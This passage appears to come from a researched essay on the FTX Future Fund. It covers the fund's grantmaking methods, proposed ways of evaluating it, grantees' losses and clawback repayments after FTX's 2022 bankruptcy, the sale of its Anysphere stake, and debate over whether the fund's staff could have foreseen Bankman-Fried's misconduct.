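The staff had expected staff-led grants to offer some easy opportunities and a good return on their time. They had also expected that other funders would have supported most of the best projects anyway, and that the method could not grow massively. They reported that their experience had been "pretty consistent" with all of this. This conclusion is awkward for a fund that had given out more than half its money this way. If another funder would have paid for a project, the main benefit of the grant is that the other funder can spend its money elsewhere, so the benefit depends on how it spends that money.

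The fund had also tried several ways of collecting suggestions. *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022) reported close to 1,000 submissions and more than twice as many comments as any other post on the forum. Yet by June the staff had found the competition less informative than they had hoped. They had also learned less than they hoped from the public forms for recommending a grant, recommending a prize or expressing interest in working with the fund, and they discontinued the forms. People were evidently willing to send ideas, but founders who could carry them out were scarcer.

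For the rest of the year, the staff planned to keep making regrants and staff-led grants, test prizes, and recruit founders for projects they wanted to see. After the open call, recruiting would show whether suitable people needed to be approached directly. The staff had begun planning and hiring for a first start-up of their own. They had also drafted some prizes, and in September the Future Fund offered awards of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. FTX's bankruptcy two months later left entrants with little hope of being paid.

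### Plans for evaluation

The staff also promised to estimate the cost-effectiveness of their grants more thoroughly, using a standard process, and to review regranting systematically after the trial ended. They did not mention a comparison group, without which it would be hard to tell whether successful projects would have succeeded without the grants.

Parker Whitfill, a commenter, suggested three ways to get such a comparison. Each required the fund to assess both the projects it had rejected and those it had supported a few years later.

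A regression-discontinuity design is one way to estimate the effect of funding. If a funder supports every project above a certain score, the projects just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the money. The fund already had scores for its open call, but it had rejected most applications even in the top band, so the first reviewer's score gave no sharp cutoff. With only 69 grants, few projects would have been close to any cutoff.

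Another idea drew on the fund's partly random choice of who took part in regranting. Economists often study courts that assign cases to judges at random, because differences in outcomes then show the effect of a strict or lenient judge. Whitfill thought the fund could learn in a similar way which traits make a better grantmaker. But unlike these judges, regrantors chose their own projects, so bold regrantors might have had different results simply because they knew different people. The fund could more easily have compared people randomly given budgets with people randomly limited to making recommendations.

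Whitfill's last suggestion was to approve some grants at random. This would have suited the open call's borderline applications, which took up a lot of staff time and were the ones the staff were least sure about. Choosing among these applications by lottery would have shortened the debates and created similar funded and unfunded groups to compare later.

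## What became of the grants after FTX collapsed

The Future Fund kept making grants through the summer of 2022, but press reports gave different totals as of 1 September. Fortune (2022) put the fund's awards at $160 million. According to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), the staff had committed more than $160 million and regrantors another $50 million or more.

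The June figures fit the lower total better. By then the open call and the staff-led grants came to about $100 million. The staff would have had to commit another $60 million in two months to reach the higher total, with the open call closed and only about $25 million of grants close to settled. If $160 million covers everything, the fund added about $28 million over the summer, and regrantors accounted for about two thirds of that.

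### The resignation

In early November, the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, relied heavily on FTT, FTX's own crypto token. Within days Bankman-Fried had lost nearly 94% of his wealth, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover Alameda's losses.

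In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded the grants. They thought the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments, but gave no figure. They offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity.

The regranting trial had been due to end about six weeks earlier, so the staff had little time for the systematic review they had planned to do afterward.

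### Promised and paid

The fund's totals counted all the money it had committed, whether or not it had paid it out. It paid some grants in instalments, especially multi-year ones, and by November it had not started paying others.

Korbinian Kettnaker had won a $158,000 grant for a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. He started in October 2022 and expected the money to arrive before his first bill at the end of term. Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that his college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold and left the next day.

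Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million in total for university projects. These numbers came from the fund's announcements, so they don't show how many of the researchers had received their money.

### How clawback worked

Grantees who had already been paid, by contrast, might have to return the money. A company that goes bankrupt in the United States can go to court to recover some of the money it paid out beforehand, which is known as clawback. An insolvent company owes what it has to its creditors and shouldn't be giving it away. A recipient may have to return a gift even if they knew nothing of any fraud.

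Howcroft mentioned only payments from the 90 days before the bankruptcy. That window would have opened on 13 August 2022, after the fund had announced its June awards. But the 90-day rule mainly concerns payments to creditors. Other rules cover gifts, and they reach back two years under federal law and often four under state law. The FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under court supervision) relied on these longer periods and sought money paid throughout 2022.

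In February 2023 the estate asked everyone who had received FTX money to return it by the end of the month, and threatened legal action against those who didn't. About a dozen Future Fund grantees, who had received between $100,000 and $2 million each, had contacted Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer. He told Howcroft that none of those he had talked to had received a formal demand, and that many planned to wait. Another grantee, who had received more than $150,000, was already trying to return the money.

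For most small grants, waiting was a reasonable choice. The fund's awards under $50,000 averaged about $17,000. The estate's senior lawyers charged around $2,000 an hour, so that amount would have paid for less than nine hours of their time. In a forum thread started by Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a commenter found that the estate had told the court it would be uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients of passed-on grants.

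The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims, so for most grantees the risk ended in November 2024. There were exceptions:

- Grantees whom the estate had already sued by then.
- Grantees who had signed an agreement to extend the deadline, as some do to allow time for negotiation. A letter demanding money did not extend it.
- Possibly grantees abroad, if the estate sued under local law. In New Zealand, for example, the limit may be six years.

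### Who gave money back

The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the US and UK that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects. They paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Cameron (2023) reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* that the estate asked a Delaware judge in November 2023 to approve the US charity's share of more than $22.5 million. The UK charity paid the other $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024).

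The settlement covered money for three of the fund's four largest named awards. Commenters in Habryka's thread found in the court filing that most of the US share was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, with another $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship. In June the fund had listed about $34 million for these three recipients, $7 million more than Effective Ventures received from all FTX sources that year. Unless some of the money went through another organisation, at least a fifth of the $34 million never arrived. Atlas seems to have received half of its $5 million.

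Effective Ventures did not have to return about $2.7 million it received in 2018 and 2019. One commenter thought the estate had a much weaker claim to the 2018 money, because those payments were more than four years old when FTX failed and it was less clear that Alameda was insolvent when they were made.

The charities promised that new donations would not go towards the settlement. The settlement money had all come either from FTX or from a donor who had agreed to this use. Habryka guessed that the donor was Open Philanthropy. Effective Ventures also announced that its projects would become independent organisations over the next year or two, partly because FTX's collapse had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many within one legal structure.

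Other recipients offered to return their money before anyone sued them. Eight days after the bankruptcy, the Topos Institute, a research institute, announced in its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) that it had begun sending back its whole grant. Stanford planned to return all its gifts from FTX, according to Pollard and Randles's *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million* (2023).

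The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety, had received $1.25 million. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) argued that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if the law did not require repayment. ARC called the decision to return it particularly straightforward, because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters willing to replace it. It returned the money in 2024, less its legal and administrative costs.

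ARC thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants on work they would not otherwise have done. Lightcone was in roughly that position, having received about $4 million from FTX and spent nearly all of it on the projects FTX had wanted to support. It offered a large part of its remaining assets to the estate, which rejected the offer.

GiveWell, which recommends charities, received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary and passed it on to its top charities in May 2022. The FTX estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, after deducting their costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds, and in return the charities that had received the money were protected from claims.

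The estate also investigated grants for AI safety. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena information from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022. That equals almost a third of the Future Fund's AI total in June, though some of the money FTX sent may have come later or from another part of the company.

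Some disputes over FTX money for charity continued after the deadline. In January 2026 the estate appealed a ruling that let Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee, direct $650,000 in bonus pay to the non-profit 1Day Sooner, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). The estate owed Rheingans-Yoo this money as pay, so the outcome won't affect Future Fund grant recipients.

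### Open Philanthropy's help

Open Philanthropy replaced some of the money that grantees had lost. Its grant page for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists $1.25 million in general support from November 2022, exactly the amount ARC had decided to give back. The page doesn't mention FTX, but the matching amount and date suggest that the grant was meant as a replacement.

Open Philanthropy announced its own contest on AI for 2023. It accepted work posted after 23 September 2022, so most essays written for the Future Fund's AI prize were eligible.

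### Two stakes in AI companies

One of the fund's smallest investments became the most valuable. Its public list included $200,000 for Anysphere, a start-up then working on private messaging that later made Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. According to The AI Corner's *SpaceX just offered $60 billion for Cursor* (2026), Alameda paid $200,000 for about 5% of the company in April 2022, and the estate sold the stake for the same price a year later.

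These are very probably the same investment. The company, amount and year all match, and Anysphere had only four people, so it is unlikely that Bankman-Fried's businesses made two separate $200,000 investments in it. The main discrepancy is that The AI Corner describes the start-up's product at the time as design software for mechanical engineers, but a new company may well have been working on both ideas.

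By May 2025 investors valued Anysphere at $9 billion, which would have made the stake worth roughly $500 million, according to Benzinga's *FTX Creditors Sold Potential $500M Anysphere Stake For $200,000*. In June 2026 SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion in shares, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. Five percent of that is $3 billion, but the estate would have had less, because early investors' percentage shrinks each time a company issues new shares to raise money. Even 1% would have been worth $600 million, more than four times everything the fund had committed by June 2022.

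That would have been an extraordinary return, but it is little evidence of how well the fund chose projects to improve the long-term future, because the fund had backed private messaging and investors made their money from a coding tool. The estate's decision to sell is also easier to criticise now than in 2023, when it had to raise cash for creditors.

FTX bought its $500 million stake in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as an investment, not as part of the Future Fund's grantmaking. Press totals for FTX's money in AI often include the stake, which cost 25 times as much as all the AI grants and investments in the June update.

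### What the staff could have known

In the June update, Beckstead and colleagues discussed their methods at length but not what would happen to grantees if FTX stopped paying. The fund had announced its spending plans without saying whether it held an endowment, and its main donor's fortune depended on crypto prices and the health of his companies.

People could see this risk without suspecting fraud. In May, MacAskill had warned of a crash, and Peter Wildeford had raised the possibility of a scandal in a question about the fund's name. Wildeford liked FTX, was grateful for the fund and could see advantages in the name. On 22 September his question had only 21 points and ranked eighth among the 16 main comments on the Future Fund post. After the collapse, readers returned to it and regretted that no one had answered.

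A different name would have done little for the grantees, and probably not much for the movement, since Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism were already well known. Practical precautions would have helped more. The fund could have paid its existing commitments before making new ones, or warned grantees not to give up other options until their money arrived. It could also have asked its donors for a reserve, which would have protected grantees against a fall in crypto prices, but less well against FTX's collapse, because the bankruptcy estate could have tried to claim it.

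It is harder to say whether the staff should have distrusted Bankman-Fried himself. In comments on the resignation letter from Beckstead and colleagues, forum users discussed a split at Alameda in 2018, when many early employees left at once. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among those who left, reported complaints about extreme risks and poor financial controls, including a failure to keep investors' money separate from the firm's. One former employee disputed parts of this account and said there had been no "elaborate conspiracy" to hide what had happened. Another, nbouscal, remembered telling at least a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, but thought they had probably taken this as an exaggeration.

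Not everyone heard the warnings. One user had asked leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried in 2021 and heard only that Alameda had been through a "hard breakup". A member of Lightcone's team had heard from almost everyone they asked that Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people. Many of those who passed on such warnings insisted on confidentiality and seemed afraid that he would retaliate. None of them had expected large-scale fraud. Effective Ventures later commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known of the crimes.

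People wrote these comments after the collapse, when they could easily have remembered their old doubts as clearer than they had been. But if even some of the comments are accurate, a funder could have learned of serious complaints about how Bankman-Fried handled money by asking the people who had left Alameda. Beckstead had a five-step check to complete before each grant, but there was no equivalent check on the donor.

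Some people took FTX money despite doubts about Bankman-Fried. The Lightcone team member had accepted FTX grants, reasoning that this left better donors with more to spend elsewhere, but had preferred a different lender for a property purchase to avoid a long entanglement with FTX. Another user suggested that grantees with reservations about a donor should state them publicly when they accept a grant, citing MIRI, an AI safety group that had often criticised its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, apparently without losing support. Grantees would find this much harder with a donor they were afraid to cross than with one that welcomes criticism.
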